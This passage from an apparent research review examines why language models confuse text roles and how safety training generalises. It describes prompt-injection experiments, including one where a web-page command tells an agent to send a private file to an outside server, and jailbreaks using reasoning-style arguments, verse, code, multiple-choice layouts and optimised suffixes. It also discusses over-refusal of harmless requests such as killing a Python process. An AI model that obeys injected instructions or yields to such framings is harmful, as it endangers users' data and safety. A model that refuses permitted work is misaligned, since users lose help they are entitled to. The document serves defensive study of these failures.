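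In a *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will obey them. Text that imitates a trusted role can gain that role's authority. Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because models infer a text's role mainly from how it sounds, and only weakly from its tag.

### What the role probes measured

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe of roles, because user messages have user tags and also sound like a user, so the probe could learn to detect either the tags or the style.

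Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each role in turn. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could not use them to identify the role. The researchers also added filler text so that the probe could not identify the role from a passage's position.

For a token with hidden state h, a probe of this kind calculates

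p(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here r is a role, w_r is a list of weights for that role, b_r is a constant, and the sum runs over all the roles s. Training adjusts the weights and constants so that the true tag gets a high probability. A token's *reasoning score* is the probability for the reasoning role, and its *user score* is the probability for the user role.

The researchers then applied the probe to three versions of the conversation about tomatoes.

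| Tags on the conversation | Average score of the reasoning text as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's messages had an average reasoning score of 3% and the assistant's answers 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue. But removing the tags or replacing them with the wrong ones made almost no difference. Even inside user tags, the reasoning text had a user score of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that being tagged as reasoning and sounding like reasoning have the same effect inside the model, and that style overrides the tags when the two conflict.

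These figures come from one short conversation in one model. A larger test, with 200 conversations and four models, compared user messages under their correct tags with the same messages tagged as tool output.

| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
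| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points, whereas it would have dropped to nearly zero if tags determined it. This test covered user and assistant text but not reasoning. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), a longer account by the same authors, notes that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well and that fewer models clearly separate reasoning from the rest. The result for reasoning may therefore apply to fewer models than the result for user text.

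Despite these scores, the correct tag might still be readable from another direction in the model's hidden states. The probe was trained on web text, which seldom sounds like a model's reasoning, so it had few examples from which to learn to ignore that style. Training a second probe on reasoning-style text under different tags would test whether the correct tag is still readable.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Readable Before Actionable* that models retain such information. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B commands that the user wanted either carried out or merely summarised. They trained a probe on examples where quotation marks went with one of these cases, then tested it on examples where the marks went with the other. Given one command of each kind, the probe still distinguished them correctly about 92% of the time. In this experiment, though,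 the surrounding words set each command's status, not a role tag.

### Removing the style and keeping the argument

Ye and colleagues tested whether style affects behaviour, using 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family. Each request came with an argument for complying, written in the style of a model's reasoning. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time on average, but only 10% after another language model rewrote the arguments in more ordinary language. In gpt-oss-20b, the rewriting also lowered the arguments' average reasoning score from 79% to 29%.

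The quality of the arguments made little difference. Absurd ones succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. This fits the idea that the models treated the argument as a conclusion they had already reached, and suggests that they were not weighing it as an outsider's claim.

More than one feature contributes to the effect. On gpt-oss-20b, normalising only the sentence structure reduced the success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing only the most characteristic two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. These figures are best treated as approximate, because elsewhere the paper reports a starting success rate above 80% for the same model.

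Rewriting a passage can change its apparent role along with other properties, such as clarity and emphasis, so the experiment is good evidence that wording matters but weaker evidence about why it matters.

The models date from 2025. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. These closed models seem to resist it by rejecting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which is still judging by style.

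### Whether the confusion causes compliance

Another experiment kept the harmful instruction constant. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. Ye and colleagues placed the command in 212 framings that gave different impressions of where it came from, and measured the user score of the command's own tokens before the model responded to the page.

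Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The score also predicted success among framings that claimed the same role. In the researchers' statistical model, a rise of 10 percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

In a replication posted on LessWrong, Mogford objected that the probe might measure something that accompanies compliance without causing it. The framing or style might cause compliance by some other route and also change the probe's score.

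Mogford found the main effects again in gpt-oss-20b, then tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but barely changed how often the model complied with 16 harmful requests. This could mean that the score tracks compliance without reflecting a cause of it. The method may also have been too weak, because steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks barely changed compliance either.

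Replacing the hidden states of the styled text with those of the rewritten text had a larger effect, reducing success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it about as much. Mogford concluded that neither method settled the question.

Mogford leaned towards the thermometer interpretation for two other reasons. About 95% of the difference between the hidden states of the styled and rewritten texts lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the reasoning score no longer predicted success once style was held fixed. The first is weak evidence, since texts with different words will differ in many ways unrelated to role. The second is stronger, because Ye and colleagues had pooled styled and rewritten texts when they reported that success rose from 9% to 90% with the reasoning score. Much of that rise may just be the difference between the two groups.

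One of the paper's authors replied under Mogford's post, agreeing that the probe's direction is only a measurement. The causal claim is that role confusion leads to compliance, whatever direction represents it. The author relied mainly on the web page experiment, which kept the command constant. Any hidden third factor would have to respond to both real role tags and the framing, and also affect compliance. In the author's view, such a factor would be the perceived role or a part of it.

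This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because it works only if the framing affects compliance solely through the perceived role. The framing might also, for instance, make the command stand out from the rest of the page, and real tags might do the same.

In July 2026, another group answered the objection with a new steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b. Their steering direction was the average difference between the hidden states of a command in a user-like framing and in a tool-like framing. Adding this direction to the tool-like version raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%, and subtracting it from the user-like version lowered success to almost zero. Steering in a random direction did not raise success as much.

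This is much better evidence that the hidden states at the command carry the framing's effect. It doesn't fully isolate role, because the difference between the two versions includes everything the framing changes in the command's representation.

Results from other models are less favourable to Ye and colleagues' account. Russinovich (2026) found in *CounterSteer* that steering along a role direction changed attack success in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. In gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher user scores than blocked ones, as the account would predict. But the injected text usually looked more like tool output than the legitimate text beside it did, so it had not simply passed for a user's message.

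Yu and colleagues derived a role direction from pairs of prompts in which a command was either an instruction or data. In simple tests on Qwen2.5-7B, steering the model away from this direction reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 26%. In longer simulated office tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the rate only from 32.5% to 31.6%, while a direction derived from successful and failed attacks on the same kind of task reduced it to 19.5%.

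Their direction may not represent role alone. When they swapped only this component between a request for the weather and a request for a sum, Qwen switched tools in 82–98% of cases at the later layers they tested. Both requests were ordinary user instructions, so swapping a direction that represented only role should not have changed which tool Qwen used.

Role confusion is therefore a plausible partial cause of compliance in gpt-oss-20b. The evidence doesn't yet support it as a general explanation of prompt injection.

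### Shortcuts in learning to separate roles

A model trained to respect roles may learn something else that gives the same answers. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first showed this with GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned it on examples meant to teach it to put system instructions above user instructions, then gave it restrictions and an instruction to drop them. The model should obey that instruction when it appears in the system prompt but not when it appears in a user message.

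The fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of the time when the instruction was in the system prompt and 99.8% when it was in the user message. The original model refused 74% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. Training made the model refuse more often overall but almost removed its sensitivity to where the instruction came from.

For their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In one, the system prompt asked the model to classify questions, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?" The right response was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The training data contained no attacks, so the model could not pass the later tests by memorising what attacks look like.

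The researchers then tested the model on attempts, collected from an online game, to extract a system prompt. It resisted 33% of them, up from 4% before training. But when they swapped the system and user texts in other examples, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to obey certain types of task, such as grammar checking, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of attempts resisted to 96%.

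The improved model also used another shortcut, treating the text nearest the start as the system's instructions. In a simplified test, inserting harmless general sentences before the main instruction reduced accuracy from 100% to below 50%. To check that distance from the start was responsible, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead, or changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. The model again became less likely to follow the system's instruction as that distance grew.

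Training examples with extra sentences before the instruction weakened this shortcut too. Wang and colleagues argue that such additions fix one shortcut at a time and that others will probably appear. Two shortcuts are little evidence for that prediction, but the second did become apparent only after they had fixed the first.

They propose strengthening the real signal instead, by leaving a gap in the position numbers between system and user text. With the original training data, the gap raised resistance on the same test from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma 2 9B. It helped less against attempts to make the model grant access without the right password, where Llama's resistance rose from 33% to 37%.

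Ye and colleagues' probe also shows the effect of position. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input had a system score of nearly 100%, whereas a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%. A system prompt normally comes first, so position predicts the role about as well as the tag does.

### How this differs from a stray code marker

Reasoning style fits the definition of a misfire. In ordinary conversations it is a reliable sign of a model's own reasoning, but somebody can imitate it in other text, and the model is right to act on the conclusions only when the reasoning is its own. This kind of mistake can also happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later follows it as though the user had sent it, though they don't say how often this happens.

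Small details can matter, as with "@@" in a line of prose. In gpt-oss-20b, the same word can raise the reasoning score or leave it unchanged, depending on whether a space comes before it. Punctuation and spacing around an opening word have a similar effect.

But "@@" is a single string, and the prose around it gives plenty of evidence that the text isn't a diff. A style runs through a whole passage, so evidence for the wrong role accumulates, and often only the tag contradicts it. Ye and colleagues found that the reasoning score of imitated reasoning started low and climbed through the passage.

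An ideal reader who knew the tags were always correct would follow them regardless of style. But tag and style agree in nearly all training conversations, so this training gives a model little reason to prefer one over the other. Pretraining probably favours style, because most pretraining text has no role tags and style is often the best clue to who is writing. In this respect, the case is closer to Tülu's response to LaTeX than to the case of the diff marker.

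A model can't tell from a command's wording alone whether the command has authority, because the same sentence can be a legitimate request in a user's message and mere data on a web page. The model also has to consider where the sentence appears. Counting the characters in a line is different, because a model can in principle do that from the text alone.

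## Harmful requests in unfamiliar genres and harmless requests with alarming words

Whether a model should obey a command depends partly on where the command appears. But a model should decide whether to refuse a harmful request based on what the user wants, which doesn't change if the user writes the request as a poem or a computer program. Yet chat models answer some requests in these forms that they refuse in plain prose. They also refuse harmless requests, such as a question about "killing" a program that has stopped responding, because they contain an alarming word.

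### Where safety training stops

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help it has learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is *competing objectives*, where a model's training to follow instructions and continue text may conflict with its training to refuse. The other is *mismatched generalisation*, where the request comes in a kind of text that the model learned to handle in pretraining but that its safety training didn't cover, so the model understands the request and answers it.

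Their clearest example of the second was Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, could follow instructions in Base64, presumably because they had seen a lot of it in pretraining. Safety training probably contained nothing like it. Wei and colleagues wrote that safety training had also missed unusual output formats, such as JSON. Their new attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 in a set based on the companies' own safety tests.

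They could not inspect the companies' training data, so they inferred the gap in coverage. They also argued that larger models would not close it, because a larger model learns to read more kinds of text and its safety training has to expand to match.

### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark and had another model rewrite each one in verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for prose to 43% for verse, but the results varied greatly between companies.

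| Company | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

"Universal" is too strong, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). Within the GPT-5 family, the rate of unsafe answers to verse rose with model size, from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest, as one would expect from Wei and colleagues' argument. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a poem is asking for, in which case their lower rates don't show better judgement.

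Rewriting a request as a poem changes its genre, but it also makes the request longer and tends to replace blunt words with imagery. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B to try to find out which change matters. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the verse ones.

They first checked whether the model processes verse differently from prose. A simple classifier given a summary of the model's attention could distinguish the two 98.5% of the time. Within either genre, the same summary predicted whether the answer would be unsafe only about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The 98.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the summary includes the attention paid to figurative language, and a prompt that contains none would presumably stand out however the model processed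 it.

Their experiments on the poems are more informative. For 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to the prose. No single device consistently changed the outcome. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases, making the prose rhyme had meant replacing an explicitly harmful word with a milder synonym. When the researchers deliberately moved the explicit words from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed consistently.

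Thirty pairs is a small sample, and Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that unusual style and milder vocabulary work together. Still, the result suggests that word choice explains part of the apparent effect of verse. A model that relies heavily on certain words to decide what to refuse will answer harmful requests that lack them and may refuse harmless requests that contain them.

### Two explanations and how to test them

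There are two main explanations for why a genre weakens refusal. *Displacement* means that the model could refuse the request, but a habit of the genre, such as completing an unfinished program, overrides refusal. *Missing coverage* means that the model never learned to refuse in that genre. Both explanations fit the same success rates, so I won't choose between them based on how the prompt looks.

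If displacement is the cause, the model should still show internal signs of harm, and giving it room to refuse should restore the refusal. If the cause is missing coverage, internal signs of harm or refusal should be weak, and more refusal training in prose should not help.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for these internal signs in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They calculated directions in the hidden states from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests:

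v = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen token. The difference gives a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the request, and a direction for refusal at a template token between the request and the answer. A new prompt's position along the first direction indicates whether the model represents the prompt as harmful, and its position along the second indicates whether the model is about to refuse. The table shows the pattern for prompts that got a harmful answer, with ordinary requests for comparison.

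| Kind of request | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong |
| Harmful, with a persona for the model to play | Strong | Weak |
| Harmful, reworded in prose | Weak | Strong |
| Harmful, in the form of code | Weak | Weak |
| Harmless request | Weak | Weak |

A successful request in code resembles a harmless one on these two measures, as missing coverage would predict. The persona result fits displacement, although a persona is not a genre. The refusal signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses, because the model answered the reworded requests even though the signal was strong.

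Chua and colleagues derived both directions from ordinary requests, so the model might represent harm in code along another direction that they didn't measure. Moderate signals also appeared once the model had begun to write its answer, so it did represent the harm at least partly.

Their training results give better evidence of missing coverage. They fine-tuned Llama on refusals of harmful requests and then tried four kinds of attack. Success rates for the three prose attacks fell from 24–66% to under 10%, but the rate for the code attack rose from 35% to 45.5%. The code attack's success rate also rose in Qwen, from 42% to 50.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the rises may be noise, but refusal training that worked well in prose clearly failed to carry over to code.

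Results from multiple-choice questions point more towards displacement. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English. They gave each one to 14 models, both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question whose options were all harmful. The share of answers with concrete harmful content was about 5% for open questions and between 52% and 53% for the multiple-choice layout with the highest average. Some models gave far fewer harmful answers, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded 6% on these questions, even by a broader measure of harmful answers.

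When the researchers added an option to refuse, the broader measure fell from 34% to 1% for GPT-4o, from 66% to 1% for Qwen3-Max and from 97% to 7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These models could evidently recognise the harm within the format. However, the option both makes room for a refusal and reminds the model that it may refuse. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 70% to 65%.

In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the harmful questions but made the options harmless. The rate of seriously harmful answers in four models, which had ranged from 27% to 71%, fell to at most 2%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the habit of completing multiple-choice questions can't be the whole explanation. But a model with that habit can complete the question by choosing a harmless option, so displacement predicts this result too.

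*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that nearly all of the 36 models tested gave more harmful answers when a request contained style patterns unrelated to its harmful content. The patterns that had this effect overlapped more with the models' instruction-tuning data, so familiar styles can cause the problem too. Fine-tuning on a particular style also made models more vulnerable to harmful requests, especially in that style. A learned habit of answering in that style would explain this difference, while a general loss of refusals would not.

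### Strings found by a search program

Some jailbreaks come from a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. The program keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The resulting strings look like gibberish and often include scraps of code or markup.

The same kind of search can serve harmless purposes. *TRAP* (2024) prints 30 strings that make a Llama chat model answer with a chosen number, which lets a tester identify the model. The strings mix pieces of LaTeX, HTML and programming languages with unrelated words from several human languages. These pieces may act as genre cues that switch the model from conversation to code, where it has learned few refusals, but this is only a conjecture.

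Two papers give some support for this. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) searched for strings that make models produce particular texts, and the strings that produced news articles sometimes contained "news" or "title". *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that some jailbreak strings also made models answer harmless questions in a programming style, though others had no recognisable effect on style.

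But the scraps in *TRAP* appear in strings that have no refusal to overcome, so their presence in a jailbreak doesn't show that they defeat refusals. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied strings that imitate the effect of ordinary prompts but consist mostly of nouns and punctuation, with more rare tokens than natural prompts. When they removed one token at a time, a few removals had a large effect but most had little, so many scraps may be filler.

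A better-supported explanation is that the string dominates the model's attention. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined 1,200 strings for Gemma 2 2B. When they stopped the template tokens between the user's message and the answer from attending to the string, attacks that had succeeded almost always failed. Copying the attention outputs at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one usually made the failed attack succeed.

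They measured the string's influence on the last of these tokens as

D = (c · t) / (t · t)

Here t is everything that attention brings to the token in a given layer, and c is the part that comes from the string. The influence values for all parts of the input add up to one. In the later layers, jailbreak strings had about 1.5 times the influence of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request itself had almost none. Strings that worked on more kinds of request tended to have more influence, with a correlation of 0.55 in one layer.

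Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens. This reduced the success rate on a test set from 60% to 9% in Gemma, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. The "@@" marker similarly draws attention away from the text that should determine the output.

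Once a string has captured the model's attention, part of the information it adds suppresses refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one such string reduced the refusal signal in a small Qwen model to about the level for harmless requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the property of a string that best predicted whether it would work on other requests or models was how far it pushed the hidden state away from refusal. *From Stories to Features* (2026) also reports shifts in features related to safety, such as one for generating harmful content.

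Strings for different models activate some of the same features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an average overlap of 0.36 between the features the strings activate most, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap between the strings and random text was 0.09. The shared features might represent code, suppressed refusal or just odd punctuation. Comparing the strings with random scraps of real code would help show which.

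Genre associations may therefore contribute to how some of these strings work, but captured attention and suppressed refusal have much stronger experimental support. Most of the strings also don't fit the definition of a misfire, because a search program chose the tokens for their effect on the model, whether or not that effect is useful in any genre.

### Refusing to kill a Python process

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a harmless question that a model may refuse. To programmers, killing a process means stopping a running program, but the question contains the phrase "how to kill a python".

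Suppose that 95% of the post-training prompts containing "kill" are violent requests that the model should refuse. Based on that word alone, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of refusal. If "Python" and "process" are each ten times as common in prompts the model should answer as in those it should refuse, and count as independent evidence, the odds fall to 19 to 100. The probability that refusal is right is then about 16%, so a model that still refuses is giving "kill" too much weight.

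Refusing a programmer's harmless request because it contains an alarming word fits the definition of a misfire well. The word is evidence of harm in violent requests, where refusal is right, but programmers use it for a different reason, and refusing them is wrong. This is a clearer case than most of the harmful answers above, because a model that never learned to refuse in code lacks the habit rather than misapplying it.

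Ordinary wording can also be a cue for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* had GPT-4o remove the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and keep the rest. A model's hidden states for harmless questions were closer to those for the remaining text when it refused the questions than when it answered them. For example, if many harmful training requests ask for a beginner's guide, that phrase could become a reason to refuse. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the remaining text caused the refusals.

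The form of the training answers also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusal statement in safety answers from the explanation of what is wrong with the request, and found that the statement contributes substantially to false refusals. Stock openings made models more sensitive to superficial cues even when they contained no explicit refusal. This may be because a model can learn when to produce a stock sentence from a single word in the prompt, whereas an explanation depends on what the request asks for.

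Rates of over-refusal vary widely. On XSTest's safe prompts, Chua and colleagues measured 10.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports 1.6% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These are small models, and rates for the newest leading models do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a newer test of 580 prompts that marks the words likely to cause each refusal, so researchers can replace a marked word and see whether the refusal disappears.

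### Reducing one error at the cost of the other

Safety training that targets harmful requests often makes models refuse more harmless ones. Two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 41.2% and 36.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% before that training. Both versions resisted every direct harmful request in the study's own test, but they were still less reliable when they had to piece together a harmful aim from scattered fragments.

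*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found the same tension in GPT-3.5, which answered some harmful requests when they were rephrased in the past tense. Training the model to refuse such requests helped, but false refusals became more common as the share of refusals in the training data grew. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the model refused 6% of harmless borderline requests, and 24% of the harmful requests still succeeded within 20 attempts.

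Chua and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the exchange between the two errors depends on the method.

| Training | Attack success, average | Attack success, code | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43% | 35% | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 16% | 46% | 24% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 7% | 16% | 49% |
| RepBend | 8% | 30% | 88% |
| HARC | 9% | 29% | 4% |
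| HARC and DPO | 2% | 6% | 10% |

RepBend, an earlier method that changes hidden states along safety directions, made the model refuse nearly everything that sounded dangerous. HARC, the researchers' own method, reduced both errors. It trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to appear together on harmful requests and to stay absent on harmless ones. For a harmful request, the main part of its loss is

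L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the hidden states and the two directions, and m is a target value. The loss is zero once both cosines reach m. For harmless requests, a similar loss penalises any positive cosine, which discourages the model from refusing just because of an alarming word. Two matching losses apply while the model writes its answer.

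HARC helped least with code. Chua and colleagues say that the method receives almost no training signal when a hidden state is perpendicular to both directions. That doesn't follow from the formula, because a cosine changes fastest when two directions are perpendicular. A more likely reason is that the training set had few harmful requests in code form, which would be another case of missing coverage. Adding DPO reduced the success rate of code attacks to 6%, but false refusals rose from 8% to 20% on a second over-refusal test.

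Training examples in the affected format may avoid some of this problem. *When Style Breaks Safety* found that a small amount of safety data in the same styles as the rest of the fine-tuning data preserved safety better than the alternatives tested. But when Chen and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, the model began to refuse harmless ones too, because the format itself had become a cue for refusal.

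They then trained the model on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with normal answers, all in the same layout. On new questions, harmful answers fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused no harmless questions. In this test, correcting the false refusals did not bring the harmful answers back. But the test used only 60 new questions of each kind, so a true error rate of up to about 5% could still have produced no errors.

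## Whether more varied training data reduces or multiplies the errors

The multiple-choice training set that stopped harmful answers without adding false refusals had only one layout. It probably worked because harmful and harmless questions shared that layout, so the layout no longer predicted a refusal. The usual advice for making a model more reliable is to train it on diverse data, but few people would call this dataset diverse. The advice can mean at least three things, and each should affect misfires differently.

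- *More genres* means adding new kinds of text, such as contracts to a mixture of code and chat. The model learns to handle contracts, but it also learns new cues.
- *Variety within a genre* means, for example, taking mathematics problems from ten textbooks instead of one. The quirks of any one textbook then predict less about the answers.
- *The same content in many formats* means, for example, writing one problem in LaTeX, in plain words and as a table, with the same kind of answer each time. The model then has examples in which the format changes and the right behaviour doesn't.

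*Defense via Consensus* (2026) gives a reason to collect several datasets for one task. They should all teach the intended behaviour, but their accidental side effects should differ. The paper goes further than pooling the data and proposes training that favours behaviour supported by several sources.

### Counting the possible errors

Suppose a developer combines 20 datasets, each with its own style and behaviour. A cue from any one of them could trigger that dataset's behaviour on a prompt that belongs with one of the other 19, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. The order matters because a LaTeX formula that triggers a tool call in a chat is a different error from a chatty greeting that triggers small talk in a mathematics problem. With 40 datasets there are 1,560 pairs, so doubling the number of datasets roughly quadruples the opportunities for error.

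Most of these opportunities may never lead to an error, and a new dataset can also remove some. For example, a dataset that contains LaTeX but no tool calls weakens the link between the two.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 training prompts contain LaTeX and 900 of them have answers that use a tool. An ideal predictor given only the LaTeX would assign a 90% probability to tool use. If the developer adds 800 LaTeX prompts with answers that use no tool, that probability falls to 900 out of 1,800, or 50%.

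That makes LaTeX uninformative only if half of the other prompts also lead to a tool. If just 5% of them do, LaTeX is still a strong cue, and the developer would have to add 17,000 prompts instead of 800 to bring the rate of tool use with LaTeX down to 5%. Even equal rates may be the wrong goal, because problems in LaTeX may need a tool more often. It makes more sense to compare prompts with the same need. Among problems that need a tool, answers should use one equally often with and without LaTeX, and the same goes for problems that don't need one.

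The developer therefore has to balance each cue across tasks. Adding fifty genres in which LaTeX never appears would not weaken this link. By contrast, the true invention questions made Tülu 3 deny fewer facts because they had the same format as the false ones but a different kind of answer.

### When an extra source creates a shortcut

Older work on images shows that adding a source can do harm even when the source is good. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They compared networks trained on one hospital's images with networks trained on images from that hospital and a second one, and tested both on patients from the two hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and scored each network by its accuracy on the group where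 it did worst.

Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine disease labels gave 108 comparisons. In 47 of them (43%), adding images from the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy, even though the test included that hospital.

The likely cause is that disease rates differ between hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so a network that recognises the hospital can use it to help predict the diagnosis. A network could identify which of two pairs of hospitals an image came from 99.6% of the time, using only the central 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others.

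The shortcut appeared only when the researchers combined the two datasets, because knowing the hospital doesn't help predict anything when all the images come from the same one. Similarly, if every prompt in a post-training dataset contains LaTeX, its presence can't help a model predict which answers use a tool, but it becomes informative once the developer adds datasets without LaTeX.

Compton and colleagues then balanced the datasets by discarding images of patients without the disease from one hospital until the disease rates matched. This helped in 45 of the 47 cases, but training on both hospitals' data beat training on one hospital's in only 33 of these. In 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had been useful from the start, balancing made the result worse, probably because it threw data away. Adding counterexamples avoids that loss, and text is often easier to write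 than X-rays are to collect.

A milder problem appeared in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained versions of it on data from six web sources and measured how well its accuracy on ordinary photographs carried over to less familiar images. No source was best for everything. Stock photos from Shutterstock worked best for sketches, and pictures from Reddit worked best for objects in unusual positions.

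When the researchers trained a model on 7.5 million examples from each of two sources, its robustness fell between the levels they got from 15 million examples of each source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million examples. A developer who can't predict which images the model will be given might reasonably accept this intermediate robustness.

### Mixing tasks in language models

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, ran a much larger test of mixtures in language models, with 751 fine-tuning runs. They had a language model write eight kinds of exercise, including definitions, multiple-choice questions and critiques of a study's methods, all from the same neuroscience papers. The exercises therefore covered similar subject matter and differed mainly in the type of task. Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the kinds in the mixture, and left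 out the kind used for the test.

The researchers estimated how accuracy on one kind of exercise changes when another kind replaces an average one in the training mixture. The effect often depended on which of the two kinds was added and which was tested. In Qwen3-32B, adding definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 percentage points, but adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs, and in three pairs one direction helped while the other hurt.

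The choice of exercise kinds in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on new mixtures, while the number of kinds explained only 11%. The worst combination was training on critiques and testing on multi-hop questions, which lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. Training on all seven other kinds raised accuracy on multi-hop questions from 20% to only 22%, but it reached 34% when the researchers left out critiques and two other kinds.

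This is good evidence that one badly chosen source can cancel most of the benefit of the rest. Siboni and Rostami also prove that when models trained on more tasks do better on tasks they were not trained on, as earlier studies found, the trend shows only that the average added task helped. This weakens a common argument for variety. Choosing the exercises most similar to the target is also risky. On multi-hop questions and critiques, this method scored 3 to 16 points lower than choosing exercises by their measured effect.

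It is unclear how much of the harm consists of misfires. The researchers marked an open answer as correct if it closely resembled a reference answer. A model would fail this test if it misfired by answering a multi-hop question in the manner of a critique, but also if it had become worse at combining facts. Someone would have to read the answers to tell which happened.

### Adding code to pretraining

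Researchers have studied the effect of code on other tasks more directly than that of any other genre. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pretrained 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of web text and code. In one series, code replaced up to 90% of the web text. In another, they kept the amount of web text constant and added code, up to half of the total. They trained five models on each mixture, which reduces the effect of chance differences between runs.

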